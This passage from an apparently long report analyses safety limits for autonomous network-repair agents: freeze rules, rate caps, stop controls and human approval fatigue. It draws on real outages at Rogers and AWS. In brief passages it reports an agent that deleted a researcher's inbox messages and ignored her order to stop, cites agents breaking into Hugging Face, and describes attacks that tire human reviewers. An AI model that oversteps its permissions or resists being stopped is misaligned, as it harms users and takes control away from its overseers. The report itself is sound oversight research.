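An agent could propose the final configuration and leave the order and the waiting to software like this. By the same principle, a safer way to take the link to A out of service at R1 is to lower the preference, wait until outgoing traffic has moved to B, and only then switch off the interface.

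This approach suits planned work better than emergency repairs because the planning software starts from a known configuration, and an unexpected failure halfway through can invalidate its plan. Smith and Pai's ban on multi-step repairs would also stop an agent from carrying out such a plan alone. For an agent that follows the draft, the main protection is to do nothing until the network settles.

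### The Smith and Pai freeze

Smith and Pai forbid an agent to take any remediation action during a convergence event. They consider an event under way when the agent detects two or more alarms of the highest severity in one collection cycle, the interval at which it gathers readings. The alarms must come from measurements that react to convergence. The suggested measurements are changes in BGP sessions, OSPF connections and BFD (a protocol that quickly detects dead links), and jumps in the number of path recomputations and table updates. Operators can change both the measurements and the threshold.

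During an event, the agent keeps monitoring and raising alerts, and it must call a person, so it is in effect back in advisory mode. In the R1 timeline, the readings at 5 seconds include a failed session and a burst of route changes. If both are severe enough, the freeze begins.

The draft does not specify when a freeze ends, so it is unclear whether the freeze would still be in force at 75 seconds. If the latest cycle contains only one severe alarm, an agent could treat the event as over and carry out the restart. The draft's five-minute timer on repeated alarms may shorten the freeze further. If a developer counts only newly raised alarms, the second cycle will contain none, and the freeze will end while routes are still changing. The agent should therefore ignore the timer when it checks for convergence, as it already must when it checks a repair.

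The length of a cycle is also left open. Suppose two severe alarms occur *d* seconds apart and a cycle lasts *T* seconds. If the cycle starts at a random moment, the chance that both alarms fall into the same cycle is

$$P = 1 - \frac{d}{T} \quad \text{for } d < T$$

and zero otherwise. For alarms 20 seconds apart, the chance is 67% with a one-minute cycle, 33% with a 30-second cycle and zero with a ten-second cycle. Collecting readings more often would normally make an agent safer, but here it makes the agent more likely to miss the event. A moving window, such as any two severe alarms within the last two minutes, would avoid this.

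The draft also relies on what one device can measure. While C and D are passing the company's packets in a loop, both of R1's sessions are up and its routes may be stable. The only sign at R1 is a fall in incoming traffic, which is not in the suggested set, so the agent remains free to act. Software that collects alarms from many routers would detect more of these events, but R1's owner has no access to the routers of C and D.

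At other times the rule may trigger a freeze too easily. A single broken link can produce a BFD alarm, a BGP alarm and a spike in table updates, which is enough for a freeze. An agent with BFD may therefore be unable to act on most sessions that have just failed. It could still restart the session with B that is up but has delivered no routes, since nothing there is converging. This caution seems sensible, but it means the agent can help less often than its list of permitted actions suggests.

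The draft also sets no settling time before the agent checks a repair, and there is no standard figure. Schmid and colleagues treated their laboratory network as settled after ten seconds without a BGP update, while Labovitz and colleagues required 30 minutes without one for the route they were testing. A router with a full set of internet routes receives updates all day, so R1's agent could not wait for them to stop. It could wait until the number of updates and the number of routes from A are back within their normal ranges, up to a time limit. It should not wait if the harm is obvious, such as a complete loss of internet access.

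Two rules can conflict when the agent needs to roll back a change. Suppose the agent switches off the interface to A because of errors on the link, and the link to B then fills up. Switching off the interface has also closed the session and changed the routing table, so two severe alarms appear and a freeze begins. One rule requires the agent to undo a change that made things worse. The other forbids any remediation action during the freeze. Smith and Pai define a remediation action as any modification the agent makes in response to a detected anomaly, which includes a rollback. Read literally, the second rule forbids the agent from undoing its mistake during the freeze that the mistake caused.

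Allowing every rollback would not be ideal either, since turning the interface back on starts another round of route changes. A reasonable compromise would be to permit an immediate rollback if the agent's own change came just before the event and users have clearly lost service. Otherwise, the agent could wait until routing settles and check again.

### When convergence goes on for hours

Critics could object that such a freeze stops the agent from acting when it is most needed. Suppose a damaged cable makes the session with A fail every two minutes all night. Each failure raises enough alarms to trigger a freeze, so the agent can never act. Switching off the interface and leaving the traffic on B would end the disturbance, and the draft would normally let the agent do this on its own.

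Smith and Pai generally prefer a missed repair to a wrong one, and that preference applies here too. They add that automatic changes during convergence may interfere with the network's ability to heal itself. The agent also calls a person as soon as it detects the event, so the fault does not go unattended.

The argument for waiting is convincing for the first few minutes, because the routers will probably recover by themselves and an agent's readings are least reliable then. It gets weaker as time passes. Even in the slower internet of the 1990s, the longest convergence episodes that Labovitz and colleagues measured lasted about 15 minutes. If R1's routes are still changing after an hour, something is probably disturbing them repeatedly, and waiting will not remove the cause. In theory, networks can also have incompatible routing policies that keep their routes from ever settling. An agent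 on one router could not fix that, and the networks' engineers would have to talk to one another.

An operator could therefore put a time limit on the freeze and approve one stabilising action in advance. For example, if a session has failed five times in 15 minutes and B has enough spare capacity, the agent may switch off the interface to A and must leave it off until an engineer has looked at it. A conventional script could apply this rule, so a slow or mistaken answer from a language model would not matter. The operator would still have to choose the threshold carefully, because if it were too low, one failure and its after-effects could take a healthy link out of service, which is the mistake the designers of flap damping made.

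## Many changes in a short time

An agent can cause an outage by making changes faster than a device or network can handle, even if it waits for routing to settle and chooses the right repair every time. Human approval largely prevented this as a side effect. Without it, the pace of changes depends on how quickly alarms arrive and the model responds.

### What a change costs a router

A router forwards packets with specialised hardware, but its control and management planes usually share an ordinary processor. Routing updates, logins, configuration changes and requests for measurements all compete for that processor's time.

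Clearing an error counter takes almost none of a router's processing capacity. Committing a configuration takes more, because the router has to parse the new version, check it, compare it with the old one and pass the differences to the programs they affect. If one program has locked the configuration, every other change has to wait. Restarting a BGP session can require the most processing of the standard repairs. The neighbour has to send all its routes again, and the router has to compare each one with the alternatives and write any new choice into its forwarding table.

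Chang, Holterbach and colleagues (2015), in *Supercharge me*, measured how long a router takes to update that table. Their test router preferred one of two providers, as R1 does. They loaded it with about half a million routes, disconnected the preferred provider and timed how long traffic to 100 addresses took to recover. The router rewrote its first entry within 375 milliseconds but needed about two and a half minutes to finish, because it rewrote the entries one at a time.

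Every entry contained the hardware address of the same failed neighbour, so every entry had to change. Chang and colleagues then added a switch that let all the entries share one pointer. After a failure, only the pointer had to change, and traffic recovered within about 150 milliseconds however many routes there were. By 2017, newer routers offered a two-stage table of this kind, according to *SWIFT* (Holterbach, Vissicchio and colleagues, 2017).

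A shared pointer helps less when a distant failure removes only some of a neighbour's routes, because the router must then process each withdrawal. Holterbach and colleagues found that the time without a working path grew roughly in proportion to the number of withdrawals, from 3.8 seconds for 10,000 withdrawals to 109 seconds for 290,000. Schmid and colleagues saw the same pattern on newer equipment for large enough events.

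| Study | Equipment | Routes affected | Time to recover | Routes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Cisco Nexus 7000 | 512,000 | About 150 s | 3,400 |
| Holterbach and colleagues | Cisco Nexus 7000 | 290,000 | 109 s | 2,700 |
| Schmid and colleagues | Network of 11 Cisco Nexus 9000s | 1,000,000 | 216 s (median) | 4,600 |

The figures in the last column come from simple division, and the studies timed slightly different things, so they give only a rough idea of capacity, which is a few thousand routes a second. All three studies used one manufacturer's data-centre equipment, and a provider's large core router may be faster.

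At 4,000 routes a second, a router with a million routes from each provider would need about four minutes to move them all from A to B, and another four to move them back. One restart of the session with A could therefore keep the router busy for about eight minutes. The earlier timeline for R1 assumed a much faster router.

An agent's changes also add to the work a router already has. Holterbach and colleagues estimated from records of 213 BGP sessions that a router with 30 sessions would typically receive 104 bursts of at least 5,000 withdrawals in a month. If the router's processor falls too far behind, the router may send its regular messages late. Neighbouring routers then close their sessions with it, which gives the overloaded processor more work.

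### The Rogers outage of July 2022

A single change can overload a router if it releases enough routing information. This happened on 8 July 2022 at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecom companies, which lost its mobile, home internet and business services nationwide for about a day. No AI agent caused this outage or either of the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outages described later in this section.

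Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of a core network upgrade. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which connect customers' networks to the core. The distribution routers then copied their full BGP tables into OSPF, according to the *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability*, an independent review published by the CRTC, Canada's telecom regulator. OSPF gives every router the same information, so all those routes reached every core router. The core routers ran out of processor time and memory and began to fail within two minutes.

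According to the summary of the review by the consultancy Xona Partners (2024), an overload limit could have prevented the failure. Such a limit sets the largest amount of routing data a router will accept. Rogers had not configured one on its core routers, but has since added safeguards against floods of routing data.

Rogers' change process originally rated the upgrade as high risk. After the first phases went well, an algorithm lowered the rating for the sixth phase to "Low", so staff could skip laboratory tests and senior approval. An operator could make the same mistake with an agent by giving it more freedom after a run of successes with a different kind of change. Malik's system partly avoids this by judging agents separately for each category of incident.

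Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause of the failure. Staff could not reach the routers' error logs at first, and they had made several changes in the same maintenance window, so they didn't know which one to reverse. The number of changes slowed the repair, although it had not caused the failure.

This is indirect evidence about AI agents, because people made this change and the Smith and Pai draft would forbid an agent from making it. But it shows that counting changes is not enough to protect a router. Limits on the router itself work whether a person or an agent makes the mistake.

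### How a backlog builds

Suppose a company's agents send their changes through one server, which can complete three a minute. If changes arrive at a rate of *λ* a minute and the server completes *μ* a minute, the backlog after *t* minutes is

$$B(t) = (\lambda - \mu)\,t \quad \text{for } \lambda > \mu$$

During a widespread fault, the agents send four changes a minute for half an hour to a server that can handle three a minute. The backlog reaches 30, so a new change has to wait ten minutes, and the fault it was meant to repair may be gone by then. If the agents then slow to two changes a minute, the backlog takes another half hour to clear.

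Retries make this much worse, for example if each agent resends its change every five minutes until it receives confirmation and the server processes every copy.

| Minute | New changes a minute | Backlog without retries | Backlog with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 4, then 2 | 30 | 70 |
| 40 | 2 | 20 | 122 |

After minute 30, two new changes arrive each minute, which the server could easily handle. But each change now waits more than five minutes, so its agent sends it at least twice, and the server receives at least four requests a minute. The backlog keeps growing even though the original surge is over, and it will not clear until somebody stops the retries or empties the queue.

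Duplicate requests for a network change can also do direct harm, because a server that processes two requests to restart a session will restart it twice. Agents should give each change an ID so that the server can discard duplicates. They should also back off, waiting longer after each failed attempt. The server can refuse new work when its queue is too long, but agents then need a rule for handling refusals.

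### Retries at AWS in December 2021

Back-off can also fail, as it did on 7 December 2021, when AWS lost part of its service in the eastern United States for about seven hours. AWS runs some basic services, including monitoring, on an internal network separate from its customers' network. According to AWS (2021), an automated activity to add capacity to one service triggered unexpected behaviour in many programs on the internal network. These programs opened so many connections that they overwhelmed the devices linking the two networks.

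The congestion caused delays and errors, which led to more connection attempts and kept the devices congested. The programs had a well-tested back-off procedure for this situation, but a hidden fault stopped it from working properly. That code had been in use for many years before the scaling activity exposed the fault.

The congestion also cut off the engineers' live monitoring data, so they had to work from logs, and it slowed the systems they use to release changes. They first moved internal DNS traffic off the congested paths, which helped but did not end the problem. The devices recovered fully at 2:22 p.m., nearly seven hours after the surge began. AWS switched off the scaling activity and added protection to the network devices.

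Conventional software produced the surge, which consisted of connections rather than configuration changes, but the retries worked as they do in the queue above. An agent's operator has the same problem with testing, because a back-off rule that passes every test may still fail under a load that no test has produced.

### Why a fast controller overshoots

A controller that acts again before it can measure the effect of its last action may correct the same problem several times. In this example, an agent with more freedom than Smith and Pai would allow can move traffic between R1's two links in small amounts. The link to B is carrying 90% of its capacity, and the agent's target is 70%. Once a minute, the agent moves enough traffic onto or off that link to close the gap between its latest reading and the target. Each move takes effect within a minute, but the readings are two minutes old.

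| Minute | Actual traffic for B, % of capacity | Agent's reading | Agent's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | −20 |
| 1 | 70 | 90 | −20 |
| 2 | 50 | 90 | −20 |
| 3 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| 5 | 50 | 30 | +40 |
| 6 | 90 | 30 | +40 |
| 7 | 130 | 50 | +20 |
| 8 | 150 | 90 | −20 |

The agent's first move was exactly right, but the agent repeated it twice because its readings did not yet include the result. By minute 7 it was sending B more traffic than the link could carry, and the swings kept growing.

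If *x* is the traffic at minute *t* and *k* is the share of the reported error that the agent corrects each time, the rule is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,(x_{t-2} - 70)$$

The table uses *k* = 1. With this delay, the swings die out if *k* is below about 0.62, so an agent that corrected half the error each minute would eventually settle. An agent could also keep *k* at 1 and wait three minutes between moves. Its second reading would then be 70, and it would stop.

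Waiting is the safer remedy for an agent built on a language model. Engineers can calculate a safe value of *k* for a controller with a fixed formula, but the size of a language model's corrections may vary each time. A waiting rule needs only an estimate of how long a change takes to affect the measurements. A faster model does not shorten this delay, so without a waiting rule it can make more changes based on old readings.

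### The limits in the Smith and Pai draft

Smith and Pai address the pace of changes mainly by capping how often each agent may act. Operators may set limits below the defaults but should not exceed the maximums.

| Limit for one agent | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Remediation actions an hour, on all targets together | 5 | 20 |
| Actions on one target in 24 hours | 3 | 5 |
| Irreversible actions on one target in 24 hours | 1 | 2 |
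| Retries for one anomaly before calling a person | 3 | 5 |
| Queries to the AI model an hour | 20 | 60 |

The agent must count its actions from the audit trail, so that a restart does not reset the count. If it cannot read the trail, it should assume that it has reached its hourly limit. If it reaches the limit while faults remain, it must call a person.

These limits work well against the simplest danger. In the earlier example of a session that keeps dropping, an agent without limits would change R1 40 times in an hour. An agent that follows the draft can restart the session at most three times that day, or only once if its developer classifies restarts as irreversible.

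But the draft sets no minimum time between actions, so an agent may use its whole hourly allowance in the first minute. In the traffic example, the cap of three would stop the agent after minute 2. That would prevent the growing swings, but it would leave the link to B at 30% instead of 70%, and the agent couldn't correct this until the next day.

The limits also apply to the number of actions, not the amount of work they cause. Clearing a counter and restarting a session with a million routes each count as one action. The draft's risk levels do not measure this work either. Asking B to resend its routes is a low-risk action, but R1 may have to process a million routes again.

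The draft's definition of a remediation action seems to include rollbacks, so a repair and its reversal would use two of the three actions allowed on a target each day. If the agent then made a third change, it would have no action left to undo that change. Operators should reserve a rollback for every change or exempt rollbacks from the daily limit.

The retry limit probably matters least. If a repair fails, the draft already requires the agent to reverse it and call a person. It also bars the agent from trying the same repair again unless a person permits it or the fault clears and returns, so three retries would normally have to be three different repairs.

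### A thousand agents within their limits

Suppose an operator has 1,000 routers, with one agent on each. The default limits allow the agents to make a combined 5,000 changes an hour, or about 1.4 a second. The maximum setting allows 20,000 an hour. An engineer who needed two minutes for each approval could approve 30 changes an hour, so approving 5,000 an hour would take 167 engineers.

On an ordinary day, the agents would make far fewer changes than these totals. If each router had one repairable fault a week, all the agents together would make about six changes an hour. The danger is that many agents respond at once to a shared cause, such as a faulty update to the monitoring software that raises the same false alarm on every router. All 1,000 agents may then consult the same model, receive the same advice and act within the same minute. No agent would reach its limit, because each would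 have used only one of its five actions.

The agents' queries could also overload the model. The default limits allow 20,000 queries an hour, or about 5.6 a second. In the test by Li and colleagues described earlier, no request finished within ten seconds at about that rate, although a larger service could handle more.

Separate limits cannot solve this without making the agents nearly useless. If each of *N* agents may make *r* changes an hour, the only guarantee is

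$$\text{total changes an hour} \le N \times r$$

To keep the total to 50 changes an hour, the operator would have to limit each of the 1,000 agents to one change every 20 hours. If a router had two faults in an afternoon, its agent could not fix the second, even if the other 999 agents were idle.

A shared limit avoids this. Each agent must get approval from a central counter before it acts, and the counter allows 50 changes an hour in total, wherever they are needed. The same software could stop two agents from working on a router and its backup at once. The draft does not require a shared limit. Its "global" hourly cap applies to each agent separately, across all of that agent's targets.

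An outage may cut some agents off from the shared counter, and those agents should call a person instead of acting. A burst of false alarms could also use up the allowance before a real fault occurs, so the operator would need to reserve some of it for urgent repairs.

Even in a smaller network, agents can together exceed a limit that each one obeys. A BGP session between two of the operator's own routers has an agent at each end. Each agent counts only its own actions, so if the limit is three restarts a day, the two may restart that session six times.

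The Rogers outage suggests another problem with a high total number of changes. If 1,000 agents are working at the default limit and a fault appears, they will have made about 830 changes in the previous ten minutes. The audit trails would list them all, but engineers would still have to work out which one to reverse.

### Control loops that work against each other

Two programs can also undo each other's work. Suppose a script at R1 moves traffic to provider A whenever A is up, because A is cheaper, while an agent moves it to provider B whenever A drops packets. If A is up but dropping packets, the traffic keeps moving between A and B, even though each program is working as intended.

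Researchers have studied such conflicts most closely in radio access networks, the base stations and antennas that connect phones. In a design called Open RAN, operators can run control programs called xApps from several suppliers on one controller. Some xApps use statistical or learned models, but they are usually programs with a narrow purpose, not agents built on language models.

Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, divide conflicts into three kinds:

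- **Direct.** Two programs request incompatible changes to the same setting, as the script and the agent do at R1.
- **Indirect.** One program changes a setting and thereby worsens a measurement that another is responsible for. The earlier case of two offices that each switched off a link and relied on the other is similar.
- **Implicit.** A change affects a measurement that nobody knew was connected to it.

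A list of which program may change which setting is enough to find direct conflicts. Finding indirect ones also requires a record of which settings affect which measurements. Implicit conflicts become apparent only after something has gone wrong.

Wadud and colleagues tested a direct conflict. One program raises a base station's transmit power to improve coverage, and another lowers it to save energy. When both act in the same half-second cycle, conflict-management software usually intervenes at once, even if the problem would have gone away by itself. Their software first predicts the signal that the phone with the weakest reception will receive. If *r* is the present signal and Δ the net change in power, the prediction is *r* + Δ. With *T* as the lowest acceptable signal and *q* as a margin based on past prediction errors, the rule is

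$$\begin{aligned} r + \Delta - q \ge T &: \text{allow both changes} \\ r + \Delta + q < T &: \text{intervene} \\ \text{otherwise} &: \text{hold back the power cut and measure again} \end{aligned}$$

In the worked example, one program requests an increase of one decibel and the other a cut of one decibel, so Δ is zero. The threshold is −95 dBm (a scale on which numbers closer to zero mean a stronger signal), and *q* is 3.36. At −90 dBm, the software allows both requests. At −95 dBm, the result is inconclusive, so the software allows the increase and delays its decision on the cut. It can wait only a set number of cycles, after which it allows as much of the cut as the margin permits. At −102 dBm, it blocks the cut.

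In a simulation with 13 base stations and 117 phones or other devices, this reduced unnecessary interventions by 30%. Energy efficiency was 2.6% better than with no conflict management, and about the same as when one program always had priority. The energy gain is small, and the simulation covered only one kind of conflict. The reduction in interventions matters more for routing because it suggests that conflict-resolution software should sometimes wait, as an agent should during convergence.

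The method would be harder to apply to routers. A wrong decision about transmit power affects one base station for half a second, until the next measurement, while a wrong routing change may take minutes to settle. The software also needs a tested model of how each setting affects each measurement. Raising power by one decibel raises the signal by roughly one decibel, but there is no similarly simple rule for how a new BGP preference affects the traffic on every link.

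Operators can look for conflicts before or after they install the programs. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) describes a method of each kind. PACIFISTA runs the programs in a test environment and estimates how badly they will conflict, while a method by Adamczyk and Kliks intercepts the programs' commands on the live network. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) points out that methods used before installation cannot verify whether the loss of performance on the live network is tolerable. An operator with several agents would probably need both kinds of method.

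Intercepting commands requires every supplier to send them through a common checkpoint. Sharing more information makes conflicts easier to resolve but leaves each supplier's program less independent, a trade-off that *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) notes in earlier research. The operator could at least require each network agent to announce a change before making it.

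### Competing updates at AWS in October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 that combined a conflict between programs, a backlog and an oscillation. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Conventional software maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for it to direct traffic to working equipment with spare capacity.

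One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan for these records. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so updates continue if one copy fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

That night one Enactor was unusually slow and had to retry several updates. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The first Enactor then replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one, because it had checked the plan's age at the start and that check was now out of date. The second Enactor deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this left the main address with no working entries. The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

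| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's main DNS record becomes empty |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the DNS records, and a backlog appears in the system that manages servers |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting parts of that system |
| 5:28 a.m. | The system recovers, and a backlog of network changes begins |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
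| 10:36 a.m. | Network changes are back to normal speed |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switch failover back on |

The backlog at 2:25 a.m. followed the same pattern as the queue with retries. Each physical server needs a lease, which must be renewed regularly, before it can accept new work. Many leases had expired during the DNS failure. When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew them all, but each renewal took so long that it timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no established recovery procedure, and the system recovered only after they reduced the incoming work and cleared the queues.

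New servers then started faster than another system could send them their network settings. Some of these servers failed automatic health checks because their settings had not arrived, then passed once they had. The load balancers, which share traffic among servers, repeatedly removed equipment from service and put it back. These changes overloaded the health checks, and automatic failover took more working capacity out of service. Engineers ended the connection errors by switching off automatic failover.

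AWS planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during a failover. This should help, but the limit applies to each load balancer separately, so many of them could still remove a lot of capacity together. AWS also planned to slow incoming network changes when the queue of waiting changes grows, which is closer to a shared limit.

AWS considers automation crucial for keeping so many records up to date, and people could not do it at that speed, so the case does not support a return to manual work. But the DNS failure is a warning for any agent that checks a rule once and acts later. At R1, the agent should repeat its checks immediately before each change, especially after a delay or a retry.

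### Hurried patching in November 2026

Several large American organisations suffered outages within a few days in November 2026. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for US senator Mark Warner linked failures at the National Security Agency and several banks to badly applied security patches. AI tools had found many software flaws, and staff were hurrying to fix them before attackers could use them. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams did not always have time to test every update fully.

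*Eight outages in six days* (Nandlall, 2026) considers faster software changes as one possible explanation for a wider group of failures. It also considers a coordinated attack, which officials have ruled out. These reports describe people approving and applying the patches, so they are evidence about the pace of change, not about autonomous agents. They also suggest that human approval limits the pace only when staff can take their time.

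## Whether people can still catch errors and take over

Human approval protects a network only if the approver notices wrong proposals. If operators remove the approval step, they still rely on people to take over when an agent cannot fix a fault, which may be harder than noticing a wrong proposal.

### How many bad proposals approvers catch

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. An engineer reviewing a proposal for R1 faces a similar temptation, because approving it takes one click, while rejecting it means working out another repair.

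Repetition makes this worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. The approval figures come from programming, where Claude Code traditionally asked users for permission before running commands. Users approved 93% of these requests in early 2026, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

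Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

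The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer responsible for R1 would probably be more careful. Anthropic also wanted to make the classifier the default. But approval becoming a habit would explain the fall during a session.

The calculations for R1 assumed that the engineer catches half of the wrong proposals. If she caught only 13.6%, approval would prevent an average of 408 staff-minutes of harm per proposal instead of 1,500. In an outage that loses 500 staff-minutes a minute, each minute of waiting for approval loses an average of 475 staff-minutes, because it delays the 19 in 20 proposals that are right. Approval would then prevent more harm than it caused only if she answered within about 52 seconds.

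Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found better results in a simulation of everyday tasks. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven. The simulation took only a few minutes, so they had less time to tire of the requests.

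None of these experiments involved network engineers. The closest evidence comes from a study of ARGUS, an AI assistant that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. *ARGUS* (2026) reports that on-call engineers relied on the assistant's diagnoses but systematically questioned the fixes it recommended. That is encouraging, because a wrong fix does more harm than a wrong diagnosis that nobody acts on. But the finding describes the engineers' attitudes and does not show how many wrong fixes they would catch.

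Network teams also express caution in surveys. The research firm EMA surveyed 458 IT professionals for *A Path Toward Trusting Agentic NetOps* (2026). Broadcom's *AI-Driven NetOps* reports that 98% wanted AI to take automated actions, but half wanted this only for low-risk operations, and only 31% completely trusted the AI's output. Engineers who say they distrust AI may still approve its proposals without reading them after reviewing dozens in one shift.

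Attackers could exploit this fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind on attacks that would tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### What people lose when software does the work

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the work of people who supervise automatic systems, mainly in process industries. Designers automate a job partly because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate. That often includes taking over when something unusual goes wrong.

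By the time operators have to take over, they are out of practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and has to correct. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Today's network engineers learned by repairing networks themselves, so network operators that hand routine faults to agents could face the same problem.

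People taking over also need to know the current state of the system. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer woken at night by R1's agent doesn't have that time. Asking her to watch the agent continuously would not help much, because even motivated people cannot stay attentive to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour.

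Automation can also hide a failure by compensating for it. Suppose a failing part makes R1 lose its routes from provider B every few days, and the agent restarts the session each time. Each restart restores the routes, so the engineers may not learn about the failing part until a restart no longer works.

Bainbridge's argument rests on earlier studies and on reasoning. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on people working with automation. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises as software takes over more of the work in four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They then measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, how consistently performance rose or fell with the degree of automation.

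| Experiments | Performance while the automation worked | Performance after it failed |
|---|---|---|
| All that measured it | +0.51 | −0.34 |
| Those comparing help with analysis and help with choosing an action | +0.68 | −0.90 |

More automation improved routine work but made recovery worse, and both effects were stronger when the software went from analysing information to choosing an action. This is probably because people keep closer track of the system when they have to choose the action themselves.

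Engineers may start to lose awareness even in advisory mode, before an agent has permission to change anything. If the AI reports that the link to A is losing packets, the engineer still has to decide what to do, but if it proposes lowering R1's preference for A and asks for approval, it has already chosen the action.

The table shows how consistent the effects were, but not how large. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a failure, and most of the 18 used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested for the trade-off with expert operators in a full nuclear-plant simulator and found none.

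Wickens and colleagues reply that in that study a plant valve failed, while the automation that helped the operators kept working. The study also did not measure routine performance, and the operators' ratings of how well they stayed in touch with the process were consistent with the trade-off. These are good objections, but Wickens and colleagues concede that the question remains open for complex work. Balfe found in *Impact of Automation* that more automation reduced operators' perceived workload even during disruptions in a complex control environment, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. These results favour automation, but a lower workload does not show that people can take over when the software fails.

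### An incident the agent has already made worse

Hochstein expects some teams to adopt Tane's proposal that agents respond to incidents first, and expects it to work in many cases. He worries about the rare incident that is too complex for the agents. Tane assumes the agents will page an engineer in that case, but Hochstein thinks they may attempt a repair and make the incident worse. Engineers would then have to understand the original fault, the agents' changes and the agents' behaviour all at once, perhaps while the agents continued to act.

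He reasons that any control system that handles many situations has to be complex, and that complex systems are harder for people to understand when they fail. He also thinks agents are less predictable than colleagues, and cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his view, better models may make this worse because their behaviour may become more complex without becoming more human.

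This is a forecast, and Hochstein gives no example from network operations. But engineers have already had to stop conventional automation that was prolonging an outage. In October 2025, for example, AWS staff switched off automatic failover. An agent could be harder to stop in time because it can try a different repair after each failure, while a failover script repeats the same one.

### Stopping and pausing an agent

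Smith and Pai require that a person be able to withdraw an agent's authority at any moment. The agent may not delay this, ask for confirmation or set conditions. They also require at least four ways to intervene, each of which must keep working even if another fails.

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Shuts the agent down completely |
| Pause | Stops all changes but continues monitoring and alerts |
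| Configuration reload | Changes the agent's limits and permitted actions without a restart |
| Baseline refresh | Resets what the agent treats as normal |

A stop control has to act directly on the agent's software, because a language model may not follow a message telling it to stop. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

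Stopping an agent partway through a repair can also do harm. If the engineer presses the emergency stop just after the agent has switched off R1's interface to A, the interface stays off, and the agent won't check the result or reverse the change. A pause may have the same effect, because it may also block rollbacks. A good stop command would therefore list any unfinished change and offer to reverse it.

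Many existing ways to stop agents come from general computing, such as ending a process or cancelling its access. In their draft on controlling network agents, Wu and colleagues write that these are mostly all-or-nothing and do not save the agent's state for recovery. They want intermediate options, such as suspending one task or narrowing what the agent may do. They also write that no standard interface lets an outside authority stop any agent and be sure of a response. An operator with agents from three suppliers might need three different procedures during an outage.

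Smith and Pai's rules apply to each agent separately, so an operator with 1,000 routers also needs one command that pauses all the agents at once. That command has to reach the routers by a path that does not depend on the network the agents are changing.

If an agent cannot reach a person through any of its notification channels, it must switch to monitoring only, because nobody could step in if a repair went wrong. But the channels include system logs, tickets and email, so the agent can satisfy this rule without anyone seeing its message. At 3 a.m., for example, it could open a ticket, continue making changes and get no answer until morning. For changes that could interrupt service, an operator could require the on-call engineer to acknowledge an alert within a few minutes, and restrict the agent to monitoring if the engineer does not respond.

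### When the agent must call a person

The draft lists seven conditions in which an agent must call a person. Some can apply before the agent has changed anything.

| Condition | Fewest changes the agent will have made |
|---|---|
| The AI model recommends calling a person | None |
| The proposed action is too risky for the agent to take alone | None |
| The agent detects a convergence event | None |
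| Part of the agent has failed | None |
| The agent has rolled back a change | One, plus its reversal |
| The agent has used up its retries for a fault | Three, by default |
| The agent has reached its hourly limit and faults remain | Five on all targets together, by default |

If an agent follows these rules and notices that its repair made things worse, an engineer will hear about it after one failed change, rather than after several as in Hochstein's scenario.

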